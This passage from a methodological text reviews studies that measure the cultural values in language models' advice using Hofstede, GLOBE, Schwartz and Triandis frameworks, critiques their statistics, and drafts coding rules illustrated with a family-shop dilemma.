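Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, applied Hofstede's dimensions directly to advice. They used 50 dilemmas for each of five dimensions, leaving out indulgence. They wrote all the individualism dilemmas and ten for each of the other dimensions, and GPT-3.5 generated the rest. In one dilemma, the user can take a medicine that would help protect their family, who have weak immune systems, but it makes the user ill every time. Each dilemma ended with an instruction to choose a side.

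The advice came from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Command R+, Gemma and Llama 3, all of which newer models have long since replaced. The researchers signalled each of 36 countries in two ways. In the persona condition, an English prompt told the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country. In the language condition, the researchers used software to translate the dilemma into a language associated mainly with that country, such as Ukrainian, and presented it without a persona.

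The researchers decided in advance that taking the medicine was collectivist and refusing it was individualist, so the coder only had to recognise the chosen option. The model that wrote the reply did this together with a program that compares the meanings of sentences, and the researchers inspected the classifications by hand. The main text gives no figure for how often the human and automatic labels agreed.

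This makes coding easy because the difficult judgement is made when the dilemmas are written, but it records only the recommended action, not the reason for it. In a dilemma meant to test MAS, two children are fighting over toys and the user asks whether they should compete or negotiate. Llama 3, answering as an Italian, recommended negotiation and explained that Italians value family harmony. This answer counts towards low MAS even though the reason given is collectivist.

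For each model and condition, the researchers correlated the countries' Hofstede scores with the percentage of replies in which the model chose a given pole. The table shows their results rounded to two decimal places.

| Model and condition | Individualism | MAS | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, persona | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.39 | −0.03 | −0.49 |
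| GPT-4, language | 0.48 | −0.04 | −0.35 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, persona | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o, language | 0.45 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| Command R+, persona | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Command R+, language | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.39 |
| Gemma, persona | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Gemma, language | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
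| Llama 3, persona | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3, language | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.40 |

Kharchenko and colleagues mark 40 of these 50 correlations as statistically significant, including one of 0.0218. A correlation that small can't be significant if the sample is 36 countries. The usual test converts a correlation r from n cases into t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²). With 36 cases, reaching p < 0.05 takes a t above about 2.03, or a correlation of about 0.33, in either direction. A correlation of 0.0218 gives a t of 0.13.

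The significance marks do make sense if the cases were individual replies. Some fit about 1,800 replies (36 countries times 50 dilemmas) and others about 9,000, as if the researchers had collected five answers to each dilemma. With 9,000 cases, even 0.0218 is just significant. But all the replies for Italy share one Italian score. Asking more questions gives a better estimate of what the model recommends to Italians, but a claim about how advice varies with country scores has to be tested with countries as the cases, and there are still only 36 of them.

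Twelve of the 50 correlations meet that standard. Chance alone would produce two or three, so some of them probably reflect a real relationship, although the tests aren't independent because they use the same countries. The best evidence is for individualism in the persona condition, where all five models have positive correlations and three meet the standard. Even the highest of these, 0.46, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between countries. There is no evidence of a relationship for long-term orientation. More than 80% of replies favoured the long-term option, whatever the country, which left little variation for the scores to explain.

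The power distance column is hard to read because the table doesn't state which pole the percentages count. Eight of the ten correlations are negative, which could mean either that the models got most countries backwards or that they did tolerably well. GPT-4o's power distance correlation of −0.1081 in the persona condition is also doubtful, because it is identical to the neighbouring figure for long-term orientation and doesn't match the change from GPT-4 reported in an appendix. Codebooks and results tables should both state which end of each scale is high.

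### Old and revised country scores

Kharchenko and colleagues found that all five models treated Americans as individualists and Japanese people as collectivists. Command R+ had the widest gap, choosing the individualist option in 72.4% of its replies when answering as an American and 19.6% when answering as a Japanese person. The researchers call this a stereotype, since the two countries have almost the same individualism score in their source, 60 for the United States and 62 for Japan.

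Those are revised scores. Hofstede originally gave the United States 91, and AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World* still lists the older figures of 46 for Japan, 80 for the Netherlands (revised to 100) and 18 for South Korea (revised to 58). By the older scores, the models put the United States and Japan in the right order. They may have picked up a stereotype or learned from several decades of textbooks that printed 91 and 46, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

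The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes the revised scores, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that the American figure dropped because of a study by Michael Minkov, Hofstede's later collaborator. *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, 2017) built a new national index from a survey of 56 countries. Across 37 countries, this index correlates at 0.74 with Hofstede's scores, according to the online supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism*, so the two versions share a little over half of their variance. Minkov's index agrees better with other measures. For example, it correlates at 0.90 with a combined index from the World Values Survey, compared with 0.70 for Hofstede's scores.

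That is a good reason to prefer the revised scores for individualism. However, Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015) still has the scores from his books, so two researchers who both report using "the Hofstede scores" may have used quite different numbers. A study should name its version and, ideally, check whether its conclusions hold with the other.

Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity may have a more basic problem. Gerlach and Eriksson mention that Minkov and Anneli Kaasa failed to replicate either dimension in another large study. Even if a coder labels uncertainty avoidance consistently, there may be no trustworthy country score to compare the labels with.

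In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued that Hofstede had no good grounds for treating the employees of one company, IBM, as typical of their nations, especially as some of the national samples had fewer than 200 people. He also doubted that a questionnaire filled in at work could reveal a national culture that supposedly shapes people everywhere else. Hofstede replied that he was measuring differences between countries, which didn't require typical citizens, and that IBM employees suited this purpose because they did similar jobs for the same employer. He also pointed out that his scores correlated with many outside measures.

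Later evidence partly supports Hofstede. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a meta-analysis in which replications matched his original country differences fairly closely, though less closely over time. But his defence covers comparisons between matched groups of employees. McSweeney's doubt about generalising from work to the rest of life applies fully when a coder uses a dimension derived from IBM employees to code advice about a family shop.

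### Scoring free text

Researchers can also have coders rate free text on a scale instead of using forced choices. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this with the nine dimensions of GLOBE, a survey of 17,370 people in 62 societies that built on Hofstede's work. GLOBE keeps power distance and uncertainty avoidance but splits collectivism in two. In-group collectivism is pride in and loyalty to one's family or organisation. Institutional collectivism is support for sharing resources and acting collectively. The shop example involves only the in-group kind, so the split would make it less confusing to code.

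The researchers put 900 open questions, 100 for each dimension, to four American and four Chinese models. One asked whether employees' bonuses should depend on merit or be the same for everyone in a role. A jury of four models, two American and two Chinese, read descriptions of high and low scores and rated each answer from 1 to 7. Two of the jurors, GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0, were also among the eight models tested, so they rated their own answers as well. To combine the ratings, the researchers had people rate 216 answers and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the human ratings from the jury's:

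Score = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude 3 Opus − 0.016 × Ernie 4.0 + 0.014 × Qwen-72b − 0.372 if the answer is in Chinese + a constant

The two Chinese jurors have almost no weight, so this multinational jury is in effect a pair of American models. On the 72 answers that the researchers had kept out of the fitting, the formula missed the human ratings by 0.64 points on average and explained 88% of their variation. But those answers covered nine dimensions, with about eight answers each, and the models' typical scores differ a lot between dimensions. For example, they averaged above 6 on gender equality and about 2.5 on power distance. A formula can explain much of the pooled variation just by capturing the differences between dimensions, so the 88% doesn't show that it can rank answers within one dimension.

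The language term also affects the results, because it takes 0.372 points off every Chinese answer on every dimension. The American models scored significantly higher than the Chinese ones on assertiveness (4.29 against 3.94) and on performance orientation, the encouragement of excellence (4.53 against 4.37). Both gaps are smaller than the deduction and would disappear or reverse without it. The deduction may correct a real bias in the jurors, since the researchers fitted it to human ratings. But they estimated it from all nine dimensions together, so it could easily be wrong for any one of them.

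Karinshak and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0 whether a new employee should point out a problem in a senior leader's plan. Both models advised doing so respectfully, and Ernie added that careful phrasing would save the leader's face. The researchers read both answers as low power distance because the employee speaks up. The draft rules above follow them and don't code tact as high power distance. A stricter reader could object that saving a superior's face is the kind of deference that power distance describes.

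Whatever the coding method, comparing a model's text with a country's score assumes that people from that country write in line with the score. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) checked this using questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. They coded the questions with LIWC, a program that counts words in preset categories, and compared the results with predictions from four of Hofstede's dimensions, for example that questions from Western countries would be more individualist than those from Asia and Latin America.

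Only indulgence followed the prediction. The results for individualism, uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation were mixed. Borah and colleagues suggest this may be because anonymity frees people from social norms, or because cultures have changed since Hofstede's surveys. The coding may also have failed, because word counts are a crude way to code values and the researchers machine-translated the questions that weren't in English.

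Under any of these explanations, if an assistant's advice to Brazilians doesn't match Brazil's score, the advice Brazilians give each other might not match it either. A sample of advice written by people in each country, coded under the same rules, would be a fairer standard for the assistant than the country score alone.

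## Writing a codebook from Schwartz's basic values

Schwartz's values are better than Hofstede's dimensions for coding reasons. Schwartz found them in individuals' answers, and each one is a goal an adviser could give as a reason for doing something. There are also more of them, so a coder is more likely to find one that fits.

### The values and the circle

The definitions below are shortened from those that *Lessons Without Borders* (Wu and Piper, 2026) gave to AI models for coding the morals of stories. The last column shows how the nineteen refined values divide the original ten.

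| Group | Basic value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Disputed | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people or resources | Dominance; resources; face |
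| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting people or breaking social norms | Rules; interpersonal; humility |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

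Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, in roughly the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive. For example, benevolence and universalism both involve caring about other people's welfare, and conformity and tradition both involve putting outside expectations before one's own wishes. Values on opposite sides conflict, so openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts between particular values, such as power and universalism or tradition and hedonism, as nearly universal.

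Researchers group some of the values differently. *Schwartz Value Theory* puts hedonism in self-enhancement, while Kovač and colleagues put it in openness to change. The refined set adds face (protecting one's public image) and humility. The table follows one recent study in counting humility as conformity, but the short PVQ in the European Social Survey counts a portrait of a humble and modest person towards tradition. A codebook for comparing advice with survey scores should use the survey's grouping.

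### PVQ scores and silence in text

*Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* presents a shorter questionnaire of the same kind. A typical portrait reads "She likes to take risks. She is always looking for adventures." A person's score for a value is her average rating of that value's portraits, where 6 means "very much like me".

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so for many purposes researchers also centre the scores, which means subtracting each person's own average rating from each of her scores. Here are two invented respondents to a questionnaire with only four values:

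| Value | Respondent A, raw | A, centred | Respondent B, raw | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6 | +1.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Benevolence | 5 | +0.5 | 5 | +1.5 |
| Tradition | 4 | −0.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Power | 3 | −1.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

Both respondents gave tradition a 4, which is below A's average of 4.5 but above B's average of 3.5, so tradition is a higher priority for B than for A. Not every analysis needs centred scores, and *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016) specifies which ones do.

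A negative centred score means a value matters less to someone than her other values do on average. It doesn't mean she rejects the value. A's 4 for tradition, for example, means "somewhat like me".

Centring would be misleading for advice, because a reply can leave values out. Suppose a reply supports two of the ten values and leaves out the other eight. If a coder gives 1 to each supported value and 0 to the rest, the average is 0.2, and centring changes each 0 to −0.2. If hedonism and universalism were among the eight, the reply would appear to give them a low priority, when the user had asked about something else.

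Even text about culture often gets no value code. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract everyday norms from descriptions of 75 countries and assign each norm up to three of the refined values. Only 3,495 of the 9,261 resulting records (38%) have a value attached. For example, the model linked the Thai norm of avoiding direct criticism to interpersonal conformity but linked no value to the Indonesian norm of not opening presents immediately.

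Automatic coders can also score well by marking most values absent. In an early study, *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to detect 54 values. Its accuracy was 92%, but on average it found only 19% of the cases in which people had marked a value. Its accuracy was high mainly because most values are absent from most arguments.

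### Mentioned, supported and opposed

The earlier distinction between acting on a value, rejecting it and merely mentioning it, together with silence, gives four possible entries for each value. These examples are for tradition:

| Entry | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The reply treats the value as a reason to act | "Your grandparents built that shop, so keep it going" |
| Opposed | The reply says that the value should not guide the decision | "Three generations of shopkeepers is no reason to become one" |
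| Mentioned | The reply brings up the value without giving it any weight | "I understand that the shop has been in your family for years" |
| Absent | The reply doesn't bring up the value | "Ask when the job starts" |

A reply can support a value and still recommend against it. "The shop's history matters, but your career matters more" supports both tradition and achievement but ranks achievement higher. The codebook should have a separate field for the higher-ranked value, because a direct comparison like this is the closest thing in advice to a PVQ respondent's priorities.

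Coders also have to distinguish opposing a value from warning that something threatens it. "If you go home, you'll lose your independence" has a negative tone, but it supports self-direction, because it treats independence as worth keeping. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) recorded a related distinction. Its 66 annotators, who had research experience in values, coded 2,648 news articles and excerpts from party manifestos in nine languages, marking whether the text presented each value as attained or constrained. Security was the only one of the ten values that they marked as constrained more often than attained. This is probably because politicians and journalists often write about threats, and it doesn't mean that the writers were against security.

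The results should also keep the four entries separate. Suppose that in 200 replies a model supports tradition five times, opposes it 15 times and does not mention it in the rest. Scoring support as 1, opposition as −1 and everything else as 0 gives an average of −0.05, which looks like indifference. It is more informative to report that tradition came up in 10% of the replies and that the model opposed it in three-quarters of those.

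Neighbouring values need tie-breaking rules, since they share a motive and many passages could fit either.

| Neighbours | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence or universalism | Benevolence for people the user knows; universalism for strangers, society or nature | "Your parents need a hand" / "The company pollutes the river" |
| Tradition or conformity | Tradition for inherited customs or faith; conformity for rules and the expectations of people around the user | "It has always been a family shop" / "Your parents would be upset" |
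| Self-direction or stimulation | Self-direction for making one's own choice; stimulation for novelty | "It's your life" / "A new city will be an adventure" |
| Achievement or power | Achievement for doing something well; power for money, rank or control | "You'd be very good at it" / "You'd be in charge" |

If a passage still fits two values, the coder should choose the one the words express most directly. Scharfbillig and colleagues gave their annotators the same instruction, and told them to treat more distant purposes as secondary. Without such a rule, a coder could reason from "earn more" to supporting one's parents, and from there to keeping the family secure. Scharfbillig and colleagues also told annotators to look for one dominant value in ambiguous cases. That makes sense for a single sentence, but coders of whole replies should be free to record several values if each has its own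 supporting words.

### The shop example with ten values and nineteen

Applying these rules to the shop reply gives two codes.

| Passage | Ten values | Nineteen values | Code to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's your life" | Self-direction, supported | Self-direction: action, supported | Stimulation |
| "you should take the job" | None | None | Achievement |
| "Call your parents first, explain your reasons" | None | None | Conformity |
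| "agree on how you will help them" | Benevolence, supported | Benevolence: caring, supported | Universalism |
| "If it isn't working after a year, you can go home" | None | None | Security |

Achievement isn't coded because the reply doesn't mention success, even though people often take jobs in order to succeed. The phone call is harder to code. It might be meant to avoid upsetting the parents, which would be conformity, or it might equally be a practical step towards organising their help. The reply doesn't state its purpose, so the rules leave it uncoded. Tradition isn't coded either. The woman brought up the family shop, but the reply neither defends nor dismisses keeping it in the family.

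Under the Hofstede rules, "It's your life" was individualist and the help for the parents was collectivist. Those are opposite poles, so the reply looked divided. On Schwartz's circle, self-direction and benevolence are close together, with only universalism between them. A researcher using his values would see nothing odd in advice to live your own life and look after your parents.

The nineteen values make finer distinctions than the ten. The reply tells the woman to run her own life, which is self-direction in action, whereas "make up your own mind about what a good daughter is" would be self-direction in thought. The split in benevolence is even more useful for family advice, because it lets a researcher tell whether an assistant tends to appeal to affection or to duty. "Your parents need a hand" is caring, and "you promised your father" is dependability.

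The finer set also creates more borderline cases. "Agree on how you will help them" asks the woman to make a commitment, so some coders would choose dependability. That disagreement can't arise with ten values. In *ValuesML*, even the experts agreed less on the nineteen values than on the ten. Many labels will be too rare to analyse, since hardly anyone asking about a family shop will get a reply about protecting nature.

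It usually makes sense to code the nineteen values and then combine them into ten, because a researcher can't split ten codes back into nineteen. The revised PVQ can be scored at both levels, so either set has a survey counterpart. If a reply supports caring but opposes dependability, the combined benevolence entry should show both, since cancelling them out would make benevolence look absent.

### Values behind arguments

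Kiesel and colleagues started from the items in Schwartz's refined theory and added nine values from three other lists, including the World Values Survey's. They sorted the resulting 54 values into twenty categories: Schwartz's nineteen and a new one, "universalism: objectivity", for being logical and having an objective view. Each category belongs to one or more of Schwartz's four groups, so anything labeled "be honoring elders" is also coded as interpersonal conformity and conservation.

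Their 5,270 arguments each had a conclusion and a premise for or against it. Of these, 5,020 came from an American dataset on controversial topics and 250 from African, Chinese and Indian sources. Three crowdworkers judged every argument against every value, which required about 850,000 judgements. For each value, the crowdworkers imagined asking the arguer "Why is that good?" and decided whether the answer might be "Because it is good to [value]". *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) later extended the collection to 9,324 arguments, including some from religious texts and newspaper editorials.

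The question works well for short arguments that don't name their values, but it makes values too easy to assign to advice. A coder asked why taking the job might be good could plausibly answer that it is good to be ambitious, have an exciting life, have wealth or choose your own goals. The shop reply supports only the last of these. Coders also can't use the question to record opposition to a value. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of someone who defends social media because it makes life easier, though it might make people less polite. They interpret this as ranking comfort above politeness, but their labels don't record the ranking.

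Anyone who wants to train a model coder on this dataset should also check which values it contains. "Be honoring elders" applies to only 1.2% of the American arguments, or about 60, and to none of the others. Loyalty to friends is rarer, at 0.3%. Both values matter in personal advice, but the model would have very few examples to learn them from.

### Signed profiles of model replies

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, coded AI replies instead of human arguments and recorded whether each reply aligned with or opposed a value. The first version of their dataset has 5,000 replies by open-source models to 2,500 questions, most of which testers had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 labelled each reply five times with different prompts, marking whether it aligned with (+1), opposed (−1) or was unconnected to (0) each of 58 specific value items. The majority label was used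 unless the five labels disagreed too much, in which case three annotators with master's degrees in psychology decided. The researchers then combined the item labels into a profile of the ten values.

One question was how much hitmen cost. A reply that warned against hiring one got +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. A reply that listed prices got −1 for conformity and security but +1 for achievement, apparently because the model had completed its task. Achievement was more common in the dataset than even security, conformity and benevolence.

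Someone coding advice shouldn't copy this. If finishing the task counts as achievement, every useful reply supports achievement, including one that advises the woman to give up her career. The codebook should apply labels only to what the reply recommends to the user, not to the assistant's own helpfulness, politeness or caution.

The signs are an improvement because they distinguish opposing a value from not mentioning it. But the profile has only one number per value, so it can't show that a reply supports a value in one sentence and opposes it in another. A value that the reply merely mentions also gets 0, the same as an absent one, which is why the rules above have separate entries for "mentioned" and "absent".

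### Do models express more values than people?

Wu and Piper compared the lessons that people and models draw from the same stories. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each of the 196 versions, for a total of 588. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 392 between them. The same two models then judged whether each moral involved each of Schwartz's ten values.

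GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals but in only 2.6% of the model-written ones. Gemini found far more values in both sets, leaving only 4.8% of the human morals and 0.1% of the model-written ones without any. The 0.1% must be slightly wrong, since one moral out of 392 would be 0.26%. The table gives both models' results for two common values. It also gives the average number of values per moral and each value's share of all the labels, both calculated from the reported percentages.

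| Annotator | Writer | Values per moral | Morals with self-direction | Self-direction's share of labels | Morals with security | Security's share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | People | 0.83 | 16.2% | 20% | 17.3% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1.74 | 42.9% | 25% | 44.9% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 1.22 | 33.2% | 27% | 24.0% | 20% |
| Gemini | People | 2.41 | 42.0% | 17% | 65.1% | 27% |
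| Gemini | GPT-4o | 2.91 | 64.8% | 22% | 73.0% | 25% |
| Gemini | Gemini | 2.82 | 61.7% | 22% | 70.4% | 25% |

Both annotators found more values in the models' morals than in people's, but the choice of annotator affected the count more than the choice of writer. Gemini found more values in the human morals (2.41) than GPT-4o found in any writer's, human or model. A statement such as "security appears in 65% of human morals" therefore means little unless readers know which annotator coded the morals.

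The pattern also doesn't hold for every value. Both annotators found hedonism and power more often in human morals than in either model's, and Gemini found the same for tradition. Wu and Piper conclude that the models concentrate on widely shared values and neglect rarer ones. They include achievement among the neglected values, but in their own data Gemini found it less often in human morals (14.3%) than in each model's (17.3%).

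The models' higher totals seem to reflect more explicit wording rather than stronger values. The annotators recorded only whether a value was present, so the totals can't measure strength. One person's moral was "Fate takes strange paths." GPT-4o's moral for a different story was "The pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage." The person may well have felt strongly about the story, but only GPT-4o's sentence contains words that match the definitions. Wu and Piper also suggest that models signal common values more explicitly.

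Some of the gap may come from the method. Longer morals have room for more values, but Wu and Piper report controlling for length only when they compared the wording of the morals. They also replaced about 12% of the human morals because those closely resembled AI-written ones. This was a sensible precaution against people using chatbots, but it probably made the human morals look less like the models'. No human coded the values, so the two annotators may be better at recognising values in the kind of prose that models write.

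Under their prompt, the annotators judged only whether a moral "involves" a value, so a warning against a value counts too. For example, both annotators coded power in a moral about how the quest for power can destroy a civilisation. The higher rate of power in human morals could therefore mean that people admire power more or that they warn against it more. Separate codes for supporting and opposing a value would have shown which.

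Measuring each value as a share of all labels partly corrects for wordiness, much as centring corrects for generous ratings on the PVQ. By this measure, the models still emphasise self-direction more than people do, whichever annotator is used. The difference for security mostly disappears, and it reverses when Gemini is the annotator. Researchers comparing an assistant's advice with human advice should report shares as well as raw rates, or have both sets of advice rewritten at the same length and coded again.

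### Does coded text reproduce the circle?

Researchers have found Schwartz's circle in surveys from many countries. If text codes measure the same values, neighbouring values should appear together more often than opposing values do.

Kiesel and colleagues' arguments show little sign of this. The circle can be split into personal and social halves, or into growth and self-protection halves, and either way most of their arguments had labels from both halves. Kiesel and colleagues suggest that arguments draw on a broad range of values at once. This is a weak test, because an argument with several labels can easily have labels from both halves by chance.

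Scharfbillig and colleagues came closer to a proper test. For each pair of values, they calculated how often both appeared in the same sentence, relative to chance. A ratio of 1 means that one value is no more or less likely when the other is present. Most ratios were well below 1 because the annotators usually assigned at most one value to a sentence, so it is more useful to compare the pairs' ratios with each other than with 1.

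| Pair | Position on the circle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation and hedonism | Neighbours | 1.42 |
| Benevolence and universalism | Neighbours | 0.68 |
| Achievement and power | Neighbours | 0.47 |
| Tradition and conformity | Neighbours | 0.33 |
| Hedonism and tradition | Opposed | 2.41 |
| Self-direction and tradition | Opposed | 0.73 |
| Power and universalism | Opposed | 0.52 |
| Stimulation and conformity | Opposed | 0.27 |

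Scharfbillig and colleagues say that the results broadly reflect the theory, with some exceptions. They attribute the very high ratio for hedonism and tradition to sentences about festivals and national celebrations. But the exceptions go beyond that pair, and the circle is hardly visible in a simple average of the ratios. Leaving out hedonism, whose group is disputed, the average ratio is 0.52 for the six pairs within the same group and 0.50 for the ten pairs from opposing groups.

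The coding rules may have hidden the predicted pattern. Annotators who hesitated between two values, such as tradition and conformity, usually had to choose one, and such hesitation is most common between neighbouring values. The rule would therefore have lowered the ratios for neighbouring values, which the theory predicts should be high.

Another, more basic reason to expect opposing values in the same reply is that people write about values when they conflict. A reply about the family shop may well discuss both independence and tradition because the woman can't fully have both, so counting mentions would put the two values close together. For advice, the theory predicts that replies supporting self-direction will tend to oppose tradition, or at least favor self-direction over it. Testing that requires signed codes, which record whether a reply supports or opposes a value. Yao and colleagues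 had signed codes, but they compared the values with types of safety risk rather than with each other.

A researcher could run the test by putting the same dilemmas to several models many times, recording support and opposition separately, and checking whether support for each value rises and falls with support for its neighbours. The researcher would need to analyse each dilemma separately, because otherwise the topics would determine which values appeared together. Until such a test succeeds, reporting openness and conservation separately is safer than subtracting one from the other, because subtraction is valid only if support for one is evidence against the other.

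## Writing a codebook from Triandis's horizontal and vertical individualism

Under the draft Hofstede rules, "live your own life" and "get to the top" both count as individualist, although plenty of people want one without the other. Triandis's types separate the two phrases by dividing both individualism and collectivism into horizontal (between equals) and vertical (ranked) forms. A coder therefore needs evidence in the text for whether advice is individualist or collectivist and whether it is horizontal or vertical.

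### The four types and the 16 statements

According to Triandis and Gelfand, horizontal individualists want to be distinct and rely on themselves, but have little interest in status. Vertical individualists want to be the best and compete for status. Horizontal collectivists share goals with others and depend on them, but don't submit easily to authority. Vertical collectivists give up their own goals for the group and do what its authorities want, even if they find it extremely distasteful. Triandis and Gelfand's examples are Sweden for horizontal individualism, the United States for vertical individualism, the Israeli kibbutz for horizontal collectivism and China for vertical collectivism.

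Two of the four statements for each type on the 16-item scale, paraphrased, would look something like this as advice:

| Type | What survey respondents rate | As advice |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualism | Preferring to depend on oneself; doing one's own thing | "Rely on yourself and do it your way" |
| Vertical individualism | Doing one's job better than others; getting tense when someone else does better | "Outdo your colleagues" |
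| Horizontal collectivism | Feeling proud when a coworker wins a prize; enjoying cooperation | "Share the work with your team" |
| Vertical collectivism | Looking after one's family at the cost of what one wants; respecting the group's decisions | "Sacrifice the job for your family" |

The scale's statements can mislead coders because type and topic overlap. Three of the four vertical collectivist statements are about family, while two of the horizontal collectivist ones are about coworkers and none mentions family. Someone who learned the types from the scale could easily code all family advice as vertical. The definitions don't support that, because family relationships can be horizontal, as when three sisters share the care of their mother equally, and work relationships can be vertical, as when an employee obeys a boss she thinks is wrong.

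Triandis and Gelfand also compared the types with older measures. They grouped their Illinois students by the type on which each scored highest, then averaged each group's nine-point ratings of statements about related attitudes. The "family integrity" statements cover attitudes such as wanting one's ageing parents to live in one's home.

| Attitude | Horizontal individualists | Vertical individualists | Horizontal collectivists | Vertical collectivists |
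|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Competition | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Family integrity | 6.1 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Interdependence | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Both kinds of individualist valued self-reliance about equally but differed on competition. Both kinds of collectivist cared about keeping the family together, and the vertical kind cared only somewhat more. So advice to rely on yourself is evidence of individualism and advice to look after your parents is evidence of collectivism, but neither is good evidence of the horizontal or the vertical form.

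Advice to be self-reliant isn't always individualist. Triandis and Gelfand mention earlier research in which people in collectivist samples were also self-reliant, often because they didn't want to burden their group. "Pay your own rent so that your parents don't have to worry" is advice to be independent for a collectivist reason.

### Draft rules and the shop example

Coding is easiest in two steps. The coder first decides whether a reason appeals to the user's own interests or to a group's, then looks for words that show equality, rank or duty.

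| Code | Evidence the coder needs | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualism | Independence or being oneself, without comparison to others | Doing something alone |
| Vertical individualism | Beating other people, or gaining status over them | Working hard; a good salary |
| Horizontal collectivism | Sharing, mutual help or a joint decision between equals | Relatives or colleagues who come up in passing |
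| Vertical collectivism | A duty that overrides the user's wishes, or obedience to a group or its authorities | Helping one's parents |
| Individualist or collectivist, type unclear | The user's or the group's interests, with none of the evidence above | |

In the shop example, "It's your life" is horizontal individualism, because it appeals to independence and doesn't compare the woman with anyone. "Agree on how you will help them" is probably horizontal collectivism, because the parents' needs count and "agree" makes them partners in the decision. The reply also mentions no duty, and the woman still gets to take the job. Someone could still code the passage as vertical by arguing that parents have authority over their children and that helping them is a duty.

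Small changes to the wording would change the code:

| Wording | Code |
|---|---|
| "Agree with your parents on how you will help" | Horizontal collectivism |
| "Help your parents" | Collectivist, type unclear |
| "You owe your parents your help, even if it costs you the job" | Vertical collectivism |
| "Your father wants you home, so go" | Vertical collectivism |
| "The salary is good" | Individualist, type unclear |
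| "You'll overtake all your friends" | Vertical individualism |

I expect "type unclear" to be a common code, since people who recommend helping a parent rarely explain whether they mean it as a duty or a kindness. Survey respondents don't have this problem because the statement they are rating already includes the words "my duty" and "sacrifice". A 14-item alternative works the same way. *Social Value Orientation and Endorsement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism* quotes one of its vertical collectivist statements, which is about doing something one detests to please one's family. If the statement didn't mention detesting the act, it could describe either kind of collectivist.

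Researchers should report the unclear cases separately, because counting them all as horizontal would make an assistant that didn't explain itself look egalitarian. They also shouldn't count a blunt instruction such as "You must call them" as vertical. Bluntness belongs in the field for manner, where the American, Chinese and Indian advice-givers differed so much.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory of relationships offers some concrete signs of rank and equality. In "authority ranking", subordinates defer to superiors, who lead and protect them. In "equality matching", people take turns, vote or divide things equally. Triandis linked the vertical types to authority ranking and the horizontal types to equality matching. But Favre and Sornette (2016), in *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings*, report that a direct test only partly confirmed these links.

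One likely reason is that a single relationship can combine several patterns. In Fiske's example, two roommates share their music freely and split the cost of petrol equally, but one gives the orders when they work on something he knows more about. A family that runs a shop is surely at least as mixed. Coders should therefore check each reason for rank instead of treating every mention of family as vertical.

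### Choosing between four answers

Triandis's everyday situations come closer than the other survey methods to giving an AI model a dilemma. Triandis, Xiao-Ping Chen and Darius Chan published a set of these situations in 1998, developed in the United States and tried out in Hong Kong. In one, a group of friends has to decide how to handle a restaurant bill. They can each pay for what they ordered (horizontal individualism), pay according to income (vertical individualism), split the bill equally (horizontal collectivism) or let the group's leader pay or decide (vertical collectivism).

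This dilemma is well designed because all four answers are possible and each is recognisable from the action alone. The shop dilemma is less well designed because "take the job" could be horizontal or vertical individualism, and the reply may not make clear which.

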